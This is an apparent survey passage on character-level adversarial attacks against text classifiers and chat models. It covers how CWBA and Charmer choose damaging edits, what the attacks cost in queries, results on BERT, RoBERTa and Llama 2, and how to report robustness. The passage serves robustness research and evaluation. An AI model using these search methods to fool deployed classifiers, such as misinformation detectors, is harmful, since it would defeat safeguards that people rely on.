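The attack is slow because each extra word adds candidates to every round. In the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it took an average of 49 seconds per news item on BERT, against 0.8 seconds for DeepWordBug. It would take longer without the restrictions on its edits, which also limit replacements to neighbouring keys. An exhaustive search over a small set of edits can still succeed less often than a rough search over a large one. For example, on QNLI, the question-and-sentence dataset, this attack succeeded on only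 17.7% of texts, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 71.6%.

### Using gradients on word pieces

Liu and colleagues found a way to use gradients on models like BERT. Their attack, CWBA ("character-level white-box attack"), replaces pieces of words instead of individual characters. If the new piece resembles the old one, the edit looks like a misspelling.

The attack first picks the words with the largest gradients, averaging the gradients of a word's pieces when it has more than one. It then splits each chosen word into a beginning, a middle and an end, using the longest vocabulary entries it can find for the beginning and the end. For example, "Dallas" splits into "da", "##ll" and "##as". The attack changes only the middle, here replacing "##ll" with "##11" to give "da11as".

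To search with gradients, CWBA temporarily replaces the middle piece with a blend of all the pieces in the vocabulary. If $\pi_j$ is the weight of piece $j$ and $\mathbf{e}(j)$ is its embedding, the model receives

$$\mathbf{e}(\pi)=\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathbf{e}(j)$$

The weights can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them. Gumbel-softmax adds randomness to the weights and keeps them positive, with a sum of one. At the end, the attack picks an actual piece according to the weights. A blend may fool the model even if no single piece in it does, so throughout the search CWBA also computes the loss for the piece with the largest weight alone.

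Fooling the model is only part of the objective. CWBA minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{adv}}+0.1\,\ell_{\text{vis}}+2\,\ell_{\text{len}}$$

in which $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is a margin loss with the sign reversed, $\ell_{\text{len}}$ penalises a change of length, and $\ell_{\text{vis}}$ penalises a change of appearance. For this last term, Liu and colleagues made an image of every piece in the Helvetica typeface and ran the images through a network trained on photographs. Pieces with similar results count as similar in appearance. The two penalties save a lot of edits. On news items, the average edit distance was 17.3 with both and 37.8 with neither, while adversarial accuracy barely moved (3.2% and 2.4%).

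Choosing the right words to edit mattered much more for the attack's success. Picking words at random raised the classifier's accuracy under attack on AG-News from 3.2% to 54.2%.

The classifier runs its own tokenizer on the attack's finished text and may split words differently than the attack did. For example, "bo", "##sl" and "##on" become "bos" and "##lon". This happened to 31.2% of the altered words, though it caused the attack to fail on only 3% of them. A more basic limit is that CWBA can only make edits for which the vocabulary has a suitable piece, which at least partly explains the high edit counts.

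CWBA's reported query count understates how much computation the attack needs. Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.1 queries per news item for CWBA and 319 for DeepWordBug, but the 6.1 evidently leaves out CWBA's gradient descent. CWBA runs 300 steps for each number of words it tries to change, and every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed the two attacks on news items, CWBA took 174 seconds per text and DeepWordBug took 0.8.

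### Charmer, step by step

Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced the Charmer attack in 2024. It uses only the classifier's scores, so it works on any classifier that provides them. Like the attack of Pruthi and colleagues, it measures the actual loss of its candidate edits, but it first narrows down where to edit.

It relies on the expanded string, the text with a blank in every gap that served earlier to count the edits of "good". Let $\phi(S)$ be the text with the blanks added, and let $\psi$ remove all the blanks that remain. Every text at distance 1 from $S$ then has the form

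$$S'=\psi\big(\phi(S)\xleftarrow{\,i\,}c\big)$$

which means "put $c$ in place $i$, then remove the blanks". HotFlip needed a separate and clumsier calculation for insertions and deletions, while Charmer can treat all three kinds of edit as one operation, a choice of place and character.

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. **Test every place.** Charmer puts a space in each place in turn and records the margin loss. In "charming", this produces texts such as " harming" and "ch arming". If the place already holds a space, Charmer deletes it.
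2. **Keep the best places.** The 20 places with the highest losses go through to the next step.
3. **Try every character there.** At each of the 20 places, Charmer tries every character in the alphabet, and also the blank.
4. **Make the most damaging edit.** The text with the highest margin loss replaces the current one. If the classifier now gets it wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, Charmer starts another round from the edited text, up to $k$ rounds in all.

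Charmer's margin loss suits step 4 because it keeps rising after the label flips, so the attack can choose the edit that puts the wrong class furthest ahead. Some versions of this loss stop at zero, which would give all successful edits the same score.

Retesting the possible edit locations in every round improves on DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which rank them only once. Suppose a review praises both the acting and the music. Once a typo has disrupted the praise for the acting, the classifier's verdict may depend mostly on the praise for the music, and a new ranking will reflect that.

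### The cost of one round

Take a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70. The expanded string has $2\times100+1=201$ places, so the test in step 1 takes 201 runs of the model. Step 3 tries 71 options (70 characters and the blank) at 20 places, which is another 1,420 runs. One round therefore takes

$$201+20\times71=1{,}621$$

model evaluations. Trying all 71 options at all 201 places would take 14,271, almost nine times as many. (Both figures include a few wasted runs, since one of the options at each place is what it already holds.)

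The saving grows with the length of the text because only step 1 depends on that length. The longest news item in the tests has 844 characters and the AG-News alphabet has 82, so one round on that item takes 3,349 runs instead of 140,187.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 places after trying values from 1 to 70 on film reviews, with a limit of one edit per text. The attack succeeded more often as the number of places grew, but the gains were small after 20, while the running time kept rising. Picking the places at random gave much lower success at every value, and the test in step 1 added only about a quarter of a second per text. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps a single place and needs 272 runs per round in the 100-character example.

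The researchers also built a gradient-based version of Charmer. It gives each candidate text a weight, feeds the model a weighted average of their embeddings, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. The search then continues from the text with the largest weight. This version has the same weakness as CWBA's blends, since the average doesn't correspond to any real text. On news items, it succeeded 86.9% of the time with an average of 7.3 edits, compared with 98.5% and 3.7 for ordinary Charmer. It was only slightly faster, at 8.2 seconds per text against 8.7. For character edits, measuring the loss of real texts seems to be worth the extra time.

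### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

The main tests used BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT that Facebook released in 2019), both trained further on each dataset. A lighter form of Charmer also succeeded against Llama 2, a much larger language model. The table gives the results on BERT, with the average time per news item in seconds.

| Attack | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: mean edits | AG-News: ASR | AG-News: mean edits | Seconds |
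|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 |
| CWBA | 72.92% | 8.55 | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |

In 2024, Charmer found a misclassified version of every film review that BERT had classified correctly, usually with one or two edits. News items, which are longer, took more edits. On the three sentence-pair datasets, Charmer succeeded against BERT 97% to 100% of the time, with fewer than two edits on average. RoBERTa was only slightly more robust. Charmer succeeded on 99.51% of film reviews with an average of 1.76 edits, and on 96.88% of news items with an average of 3.73.

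Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the rival attacks with their default settings, not with an equal edit budget. Charmer could make up to ten edits, or twenty on news items, while the others had their own limits on how much they could change. On these two datasets Charmer had a higher success rate with fewer edits on average, so a larger budget is unlikely to explain its lead. However, it could choose from a wider range of edits than some of its rivals. When the researchers applied the Pruthi-Jones constraints to Charmer on film reviews, its success rate fell to 96.65% and its average rose to 1.86 edits. Its lead over the attack of Pruthi and colleagues, which has similar but tighter constraints, shrank from nine percentage points to about six.

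The attacks also differed in how many queries they used. A typical news item has around 235 characters. At that length, Charmer would need roughly 2,100 queries per round and nearly 8,000 for an average successful attack, about 25 times the 319 that Liu and colleagues counted for DeepWordBug. An attacker who pays for each query might therefore prefer DeepWordBug, even though it is the weaker attack.

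The edit counts appear to cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the difficult texts gets a misleadingly low average. On RTE, a sentence-pair dataset, Charmer-Fast averaged 1.36 edits and Charmer 1.55, but Charmer-Fast succeeded on 89.6% of the texts and Charmer on 97.0%. The researchers attribute Charmer-Fast's lower average to its failures.

The same attack can also produce quite different results in different tests. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepWordBug reduced BERT's accuracy on news items from 95.1% to 23.7%, an ASR of 75%, compared with 61% in the table. Their own attack reduced it to 3.2%, an ASR of 97%, compared with 87% in the table. Both groups used 1,000 test items but trained or obtained their BERT models separately, and DeepWordBug's average edit distance was twice as high in the earlier tests. A gap of a few points between attacks from different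 papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is stronger.

### What the successful edits look like

Charmer most often inserts punctuation or symbols, such as brackets, question marks and dollar signs. One review lost its positive label when Charmer changed "nolan", a director's name, to "no$an". HotFlip mostly replaced characters and rarely inserted them, so the preferred kind of edit depends on the search method and the classifier as well as the language. On news items, Charmer's edits cluster near the beginning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies heavily on the headline, which usually comes first.

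Some of the edits are questionable. The paper prints Charmer's output for the first three MNLI pairs that BERT classified correctly. In one, "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" became "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits". In another, articles that "are not able to be searched" became articles that "are Got able to be searched". This edit removes the negation on which the correct label depends, so the classifier's new answer is arguably not an error. The third edit, "p4art" for "part", is harmless. Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the 100% success rate on MNLI is somewhat inflated.

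The edits are also specific to the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took texts that fooled one model and tested them on another, as an attacker without access to the target's scores might do. The highest share of texts that fooled the second model was 55.5%, on MNLI, and the share on AG-News never exceeded 9.8%. Most of these edits exploit quirks of one model, so the search needs many queries to that model.

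### What greedy search can miss

Charmer is greedy: it makes the edit that looks best now and builds on it. This fails when two edits work only as a pair. Imagine a review that calls a film "charming" twice and also mentions a "good" score. Misspelling one "charming" barely matters while the other remains. With invented margins, and a budget of two edits, the situation might look like this:

| Misspelt words | Margin loss |
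|---|---|
| none | −2.0 |
| first "charming" | −1.9 |
| second "charming" | −1.9 |
| "good" | −1.2 |
| "good" and either "charming" | −1.1 |
| both "charming"s | +0.3 |

A greedy search misspells "good" first because that edit helps most on its own. Its second edit brings the margin only to −1.1, so the attack fails even though an adversarial example exists. Retesting each position after the first edit doesn't help, because misspelling either "charming" has little effect while the other is intact.

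A beam search that kept the best two texts would find the pair here, because it would extend the version with one misspelt "charming" as well as the version with the misspelt "good". But a real sentence has thousands of single edits, and half of a useful pair may rank far below the top ten. A beam of ten would also increase the model evaluations in each of Charmer's later rounds on a 100-character text from 1,621 to about 16,000.

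Charmer can miss damaging edits even when it changes only one character, because it ranks positions by testing them with a space and tries other characters only at the top 20. A position where a space has little effect may still be vulnerable to another character.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid greedy search in a different setting. Their attack, *LBA*, replaces words with synonyms and receives only the classifier's labels, so it has no margin to guide the search. They point out that a typical greedy attack settles one position and never returns to it, which rules out more and more combinations as the search goes on. LBA starts from a text with enough random synonyms to flip the label, then looks for a better version. At each step it changes one randomly chosen word, and it may accept the result even if it looks slightly worse than the current text. It can change the same word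 any number of times. Positions that appear often in successful versions gain weight, so the search gradually concentrates on them. Guo and colleagues report better results than earlier label-only attacks on six language models, under the same query limits.

Such random moves could help character attacks too, because a search that sometimes accepts an unpromising edit can find pairs of edits that a greedy search misses. LBA would need changes first, because it judges candidates partly by grammar and by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Misspellings raise perplexity even when readers understand them. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. An attack that favored low perplexity would therefore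 reverse the verdict rather than double a letter. LBA also changes only words that its random starting text already altered, so it can still miss a damaging pair if the starting text left one of the two words unchanged.

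## How success grows with the budget, and how to measure it

With up to ten edits per review, Charmer fooled BERT on every film review that BERT had classified correctly. With one edit, it fooled BERT on 64.02% of them. Calculating BERT's accuracy under the one-edit attack also requires its accuracy before the attack, because the 64.02% covers only reviews it had classified correctly.

### From success rate to accuracy

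Take a test set of $N$ texts. A model classifies $C$ of them correctly, and an attack then fools it on $F$ of those. Clean accuracy is $C/N$ and the attack success rate is $F/C$. The model still gets $C-F$ texts right, so

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=\frac{C-F}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\left(1-\frac{F}{C}\right)=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

In the one-edit test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, $N$ is 872 and $C$ is 806. A success rate of 64.02% works out at 516 fooled texts, which leaves 290 correct, or 33.3% of the 872. The formula gives the same answer: $0.9243\times(1-0.6402)=0.333$. (It assumes that nobody attacks the 66 reviews that BERT got wrong from the start, since an edit might accidentally correct one.)

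Two models can have the same ASR but different adversarial accuracy. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. *Robustness in Both Domains* used CLIP to classify news items by choosing one picture for each category and assigning each item to the category whose picture matched it best. The paper then attacked CLIP and two larger open-source versions with Charmer at $k=1$. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula.

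| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.4% | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 71.1% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 67.3% | 35.8% | 46.8% |

The two OpenCLIP models have almost the same ASR, but ViT-H/14 classifies more items correctly under attack because its clean accuracy is higher. Larger differences in clean accuracy have larger effects. At an ASR of 50%, accuracy under attack is 47.5% for a model with 95% clean accuracy and 30% for one with 60%.

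ASR is better for comparing attacks on one model because it excludes texts the model misclassified before any edit. Adversarial accuracy is more useful for choosing between models, since a wrong answer harms the user whether or not an edit caused it.

### Success as a function of $k$

For each correctly classified text $S$, let $r(S)$ be the number of edits the attack needs to change the label. The attack success rate (ASR) at budget $k$ is the share of these texts with $r(S)\le k$. The curve of ASR against $k$ never falls, because any edited text within $k$ edits of the original is also within $k+1$.

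The average of $r(S)$ contains information about this curve. If the attack eventually succeeds on every text, then

$$\text{mean edits}=1+\big(1-\text{ASR}_1\big)+\big(1-\text{ASR}_2\big)+\big(1-\text{ASR}_3\big)+\dots$$

Every text needs at least one edit, which accounts for the 1. Texts that survive one edit need at least one more, which adds their share, and so on. For BERT on film reviews, the mean was 1.47 and $1-\text{ASR}_1$ was 0.36, so the later terms add up to about 0.11. The share of texts that survive two edits is therefore at most about 0.11. The share that survive three is at most about 0.055, because the terms never increase.

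| Edit budget | ASR | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 33.3% |
| 2 | at least 88% | at most 11% |
| 3 | at least 94% | at most 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The middle rows are limits calculated from the published averages, with some allowance for rounding. They assume that the one-edit and ten-edit tests ran the same attack, as their settings suggest. On MNLI, Charmer also succeeded on every pair and needed only 1.14 edits on average, so by the same reasoning it must have succeeded with a single edit on at least 85% of pairs.

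Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the first one or two edits, so testing these models with a budget of ten edits reveals little more than testing them with a budget of three. Smaller budgets also leave less room for edits that change the meaning of the text.

CLIP ViT-L/14 lost accuracy more gradually on news items. One edit reduced its accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%, and four or more edits brought it close to zero. Four edits is still a very small budget for texts of more than 200 characters.

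The edits also made the same model worse at image search. In a test with 1,000 captions, the matching picture ranked first for 49.1% of the original captions, 37.3% after one edit and 30.7% after two. The decline is milder than for news classification, but the attack was more constrained. It could not create new English words, and it had to push each caption toward an unrelated target text, even though any wrong picture would have made the search fail. The results therefore don't show that CLIP is more robust at search than at classification.

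### Why the average number of edits can mislead

The formula for the mean works only when the attack succeeds on every text. When the attack fails on some texts, as Charmer-Fast does on RTE, an average over only the successes is too low because it leaves out the difficult texts.

Averaging the number of edits over successful attacks only can make a worse attack look more efficient. Suppose five texts can each be flipped with one edit and another five need four edits each. An attack that finds adversarial examples for all ten averages 2.5 edits, while an attack that finds them only for the five easy texts averages 1.

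Something similar happened on QNLI, the question-and-sentence dataset. Against BERT, Pruthi and colleagues' attack averaged 1.57 edits and Charmer averaged 1.94. But the first average covers 17.70% of the texts and the second covers 97.68%, so almost all the difficult texts raise only Charmer's average.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the classifier in the ten-text example is improved so that no attack within the budget succeeds on the five difficult texts. The average falls from 2.5 edits to 1, which makes the classifier look easier to fool, even though its adversarial accuracy has risen from zero to 50%.

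Comparing two attacks only on texts where both succeed removes the bias, but it also discards the texts on which they differ most. Another option is to report the median number of edits, counting every failure as needing more edits than the budget allows. For Charmer on film reviews, the median is one edit, since one edit was enough for 64% of the texts. For the attack of Pruthi and colleagues on QNLI, the median exceeds the budget because more than half of the attacks failed. The full curve of ASR against $k$ is better than either, and it requires no extra computation when an attack stops at its first success.

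### Longer texts and proportional budgets

In the 2025 paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the news items on which small classifiers withstood every possible single edit were 27 characters longer on average than the others. This gap may partly reflect that longer items are easier to classify even without edits, which would make it weaker evidence that length protects a text. The classifiers had a clean accuracy of 74.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.07%, so the other items made up about 38% of the total. If these include the items misclassified without any edit, as the definition of robust accuracy implies, those account for about two-thirds of the 38%.

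The same paper avoids this problem by comparing two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The task is the same, but SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB of whole reviews. The researchers trained three versions of their classifier on each dataset. Among texts that a classifier got right, at least one single edit changed the label for 30% to 38% of the sentences and 10% to 23% of the reviews. With two edits, Charmer succeeded on 56% to 69% of the sentences and 20% to 42% of the reviews. The classifiers for the two datasets differed slightly in design and the reviews come from different sources, but length is the most obvious explanation for the gap.

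A budget of $k=2$ is therefore a much easier test for a long review than for a short sentence. One remedy is to increase the budget with the length of the text. The 10% rule in *HotFlip* allows ten edits in a film-review sentence of average length, 23 in a typical news item and 84 in the longest news item. Charmer allows ten edits for sentences and twenty for news, which is roughly the same proportion for typical texts.

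Charmer's results on BERT give some support for setting the budget in proportion to text length. The attack needed 1.47 edits for sentences of about 106 characters and 3.68 for news items of about 235, or 1.4 and 1.6 edits per 100 characters. The two tasks differ in more than length, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

An edit budget proportional to text length can be too strict for short texts and too loose for long ones. If the limit is 1% of the characters, rounded down, an attacker can't edit any text under 100 characters. The same limit allows 20 edits to a 2,000-character review, and the attacker can make all of them in the one sentence that states the verdict. A fixed budget can be too loose for short texts, since ten edits can change half of a 20-character review.

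A proportional budget makes more sense for ordinary typing mistakes, since people who type more make more mistakes. For deliberate attacks, a fixed budget of one or two edits is easier to interpret, provided researchers also report results separately for short and long texts. Otherwise, the average over a dataset of texts that vary widely in length can depend mostly on how many short texts it contains.

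### Computation as a second budget

An attacker limited to one edit still has to find an edit that works, and each text they try uses a query. Guo and colleagues point out that queries to a commercial service cost money, and that a long series of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. They therefore include a maximum number of queries in their definition of the attack problem. The attack success rate (ASR) then depends on two budgets, the number of edits and the number of queries.

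Ordinary Charmer, which tries every character at 20 positions, needs about 1,334 queries per round on an average film-review sentence, where the alphabet has 55 characters. Charmer-Fast, which uses one position, needs 270. On a typical news item, where the alphabet has 82 characters, they need about 2,131 and 554. The following table shows how many rounds, and therefore edits, each version can complete under three query limits.

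| Query limit | Film review, Charmer | Film review, Charmer-Fast | News item, Charmer | News item, Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 22 | 2 | 10 |

Without a query limit, ordinary Charmer is a stronger attack than Charmer-Fast. With a limit of 1,500 queries, Charmer-Fast can make two edits to a typical news item, while ordinary Charmer can't finish choosing its first. At 350 queries, neither finishes a round on such an item, but DeepWordBug could often finish within the limit, since it averaged 319 queries per news item in the tests by Liu and colleagues. A robustness test should therefore use an attack suited to its query limit.

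On news, a limit of 1,500 queries can make a classifier look robust against ordinary Charmer because the attack runs out of queries before it succeeds. Poor search has the same effect. Against the same BERT model on QNLI, about 82% of correct answers survived the attack of Pruthi and colleagues, while about 2% survived Charmer, though part of the difference comes from the earlier attack's stricter rules on edits. A defense can also appear to work merely because it disrupts one search method, which is a reason to test it with several.

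The 2025 paper compares Charmer with an exhaustive search at $k=1$, on twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, to measure how much Charmer misses. Charmer's adversarial accuracy was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the true robust accuracy. For one version of the AG-News classifier, for example, it was 62.20%, compared with a true 62.07%. The time saved varied widely. For one classifier on IMDB, exhaustive search took about 130 seconds per review and Charmer took 14, but on the short SST-2 sentences the times were 2.3 and 1.8 seconds.

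That is strong evidence that trying 20 positions is enough for one edit on these classifiers. But they read text one character at a time, so they lack the abrupt changes that BERT's tokenizer can cause. The researchers also couldn't finish an exhaustive search at $k=2$, the smallest budget at which a greedy search can miss a successful pair of edits. For larger budgets, nobody knows how far Charmer's figures are above the true ones.

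Two checks can reveal a weak attack without an exhaustive search. Accuracy should never rise when the edit budget increases, because a larger budget still permits all the earlier edits. And with a large enough budget and no other restrictions, the success rate should approach 100%, because the attacker can turn the text into one from another class. TextBugger's results on news items look suspicious by this second standard. Its successful attacks averaged nearly 20 edits, yet it failed on about half the items. Charmer could flip most of the items TextBugger missed with far fewer edits.

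### BODEGA: one score instead of a fixed budget

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object to fixed budgets because no single limit suits every task. They also object that a drop in accuracy does not show how many queries the attack used. As an alternative, they propose BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation classifiers.

BODEGA has four tasks, each with two possible labels and between 400 and 416 texts to attack. The classifier must recognize:

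- news articles from strongly partisan outlets;
- sentences that use propaganda techniques;
- false claims, given evidence to check them against;
- rumours on social media.

The labels are more precise in the propaganda task, where professional annotators marked the relevant passages in 371 newspaper articles, than in the partisan-news task, where every article gets its publisher's label. A sober weather report from a partisan outlet therefore counts as not credible. When a classifier changes its answer on such an article, it may be wrong only according to the dataset's label.

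For each attacked text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{BODEGA score}=\text{confusion}\times\text{semantic similarity}\times\text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For semantic similarity, a trained language model estimates how close the two texts are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Character similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, divided by the length of the longer text:

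$$\text{character similarity}=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')}{\max(|S|,|S'|)}$$

Replacing two letters in a four-letter word gives a character similarity of $1-2/4=0.5$, while two replacements in a 200-character text give $1-2/200=0.99$. Inserting two letters into the four-letter word gives $1-2/6\approx0.67$, because the number of edits is divided by the length of the longer text, which is now six letters. Insertions therefore score slightly higher than replacements in very short texts. In long texts, character similarity is nearly the same for one edit as for five.

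The benchmark averages the scores over all texts and reports the number of queries separately. This lets researchers compare character-level attacks with word-level ones without first deciding how many character edits equal one synonym substitution. Dividing by length also makes the score count edits in proportion to the size of the text.

Multiplying success rate, semantic similarity and character similarity into one score can hide large differences between attacks. An attack that succeeds on half the texts, with a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.98, scores $0.5\times0.90\times0.98=0.441$. An attack that succeeds on 90% of the texts, with both similarities at 0.70, also scores 0.441. The first makes edits that a reader might overlook, while the second changes much more of the text and fools the classifier far more often. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier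 needs the three components as well as their product. Misspellings may also lower the semantic score unfairly if the language model that computes it handles misspelt words poorly.

Przybyła and colleagues found that newer and larger models were often more vulnerable to attack than older ones. Attacks on Gemma, a language model from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Because the benchmark includes attacks that replace whole words, this result is only weak evidence about misspellings in particular.

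### What to report

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured. Clean accuracy matters because a useless classifier can have a low ASR. About 29% of the texts in BODEGA's propaganda data contain propaganda, so a program that always outputs "no propaganda" would have a clean accuracy of about 71% and an ASR of zero.

The alphabet affects both the edits and the number of queries, and its size varies between datasets. The alphabet that Abad Rocamora and colleagues took from QNLI has 233 characters, including Chinese ones, compared with 55 for SST-2. BERT's tokenizer doesn't recognize some of the QNLI characters and replaces them with a placeholder, which appeared in about 11% of Charmer's attacked texts on that dataset. When the researchers repeated the attack without those characters, the ASR was still 97.68%, and the average number of edits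 was 1.95 instead of 1.94. This second test was needed to show that the unusual characters made no real difference here.

Sample size limits how precisely we can compare results. With 872 texts, an adversarial accuracy of 33.3% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 400 texts and an accuracy near 50%, the margin is about five. If a defense improves accuracy by two points on a test of either size, the improvement may be due to chance.

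A complete report of the one-edit result for BERT could look like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Permitted edits | insertion, deletion or replacement of a character, anywhere in the text |
| Alphabet | the 55 characters that occur in the dataset |
| Edit budget | $k=1$ |
| Attack | Charmer, trying every character at 20 positions |
| Query limit | none; about 1,334 queries for a sentence of average length |
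| Sample | 872 film-review sentences, one trained model |
| Clean accuracy | 92.43% |
| ASR | 64.02% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 33.3%, an upper bound on robust accuracy |

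## Language models tested with typos and chosen edits

BERT needs further training before it can sort film reviews, but a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, only needs to be given a review and asked whether it is positive. To test large language models on misspelt text, some researchers scatter random typos through the input and report the average score, while others search for the most damaging edits, as Charmer does.

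### How a prompted model becomes a classifier

A language model reads a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To turn such a model into a classifier, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the text $S$ between two pieces of fixed prompt, $P_1$ and $P_2$. For example, $P_1$ might be "Is this review positive or negative?" and $P_2$ might be "Answer:". The classifier then compares the probabilities of the words that name the classes. If $w_y$ is the word for class $y$, a natural score is

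$$f(S)_y=\ln p\,(w_y \mid P_1\oplus S\oplus P_2)$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts end to end.

In an invented example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 48%, "negative" 12%, and other words, such as "The", the remaining 40%. The margin loss is $\ln 0.12-\ln 0.48=-1.39$, so the label is positive. If an edit changes the first two probabilities to 20% and 25%, the margin becomes $+0.22$ and the label becomes negative, even though more than half of the probability is now on words that name neither class. With these scores, an attack can proceed as it does on BERT. It edits only the review, not the instructions.

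The classifier is the model together with its prompt. Changing the label words in the prompt, for example to "good" and "bad", changes the scores and may change the attack success rate. The method also needs next-token probabilities, but companies that sell model access often return only the generated words or a few of the highest probabilities. The method is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because no single next-token probability determines the label. An attacker would have to wait for a full answer to every edited text, and might get different answers to the same text on different runs.

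### Charmer against Llama 2

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported that Charmer succeeded more than 95% of the time against two chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had released in 2023. Llama 2-Chat 7B has seven billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as BERT's roughly 110 million, but it offered very little extra protection against chosen edits. The attack is slower against the larger model because each query takes more computation.

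Testing with random typos takes much less computation than testing with chosen edits, but it is a poor measure of worst-case accuracy. If the edit budget allows the typos in the test, accuracy on them is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attacker could have chosen the same typos. The bound can be very loose, as it was for BERT, where there was a large gap in accuracy between random and chosen typos.

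### Random typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that imitates human typing mistakes. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that different hands would type. It changes long words more often than short ones, and letters towards the middle or end of a word more often than those near the start. It leaves numbers unchanged, including number words such as "three", so that arithmetic problems keep their answers. On average, English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

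The researchers tested nine small open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tested each with and without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A typo rate of 10% meant one typo for every ten words, so a 20-word question received eight typos at 40% and fourteen at 70%.

The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI task, Qwen's score barely changed at a 10% typo rate, and OLMo lost less than ten points even at 70%. On school mathematics problems, Qwen's score fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

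That conclusion needs some care, because a model that guesses gets about a third of XNLI questions right, since each has three possible answers, but almost no arithmetic problems. The following scores come from a smaller test of one four-billion-parameter Gemma model in up to four languages. The test also includes two other kinds of typos for comparison with the keyboard-based ones.

| Source of the typos | XNLI, 10% | XNLI, 70% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 70% |
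|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard-based program | 55.8 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| Edits from Wikipedia's history | 57.7 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| Same operations, ignoring the keyboard | 56.3 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 12.0 |

With keyboard-based typos, the XNLI inference score fell from 22 to 10 points above guessing, a loss of more than half, while the mathematics score fell by 28%. By this measure, inference was more fragile, at least for this model. Inference also lost more with the Wikipedia edits, about 77% against 69% for mathematics. Mathematics lost the larger share only with the typos that ignored the keyboard, about 74% against 68% for inference.

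Larger models lost less of their score to typos in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in Qwen. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest OLMo lost 9.5% and the largest 4.3%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, while the one in between lost 8.2%. Giving the models more solved examples in the prompt raised their scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelt questions.

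The language of the questions mattered at least as much as model size. With 10% typos, Qwen's score fell by 5.6% on English questions and by 17.5% on Bengali ones. Gemma's score rose slightly on English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell by 11.9% on Russian. Robustness in English is therefore a poor guide to how the same model handles misspelt Russian or Bengali.

### A character of noise after every letter

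In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) used far heavier noise. They inserted one, two or three meaningless characters, usually invisible, after every character of a problem to make online exam questions hard to paste into a chatbot. The edits follow a fixed pattern, so they are neither ordinary typos nor chosen against a particular model, but they show how much corruption a model can tolerate.

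Some models coped well with inserted characters. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out its reasoning, solved 94.4% of the clean problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It solved 88.5% with one character inserted after each original character, and 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B, which also wrote out its reasoning, fell from 95.6% on clean problems to 57.5% with one insertion and 2.2% with three. Llama 3 models could hardly handle the noise.

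Qwen did better when it first wrote a clean copy of the problem. Without extended reasoning, its accuracy with one insertion was 43.4%. An instruction to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. So part of the failure came from how the model processed the text, not from an inability to read it.

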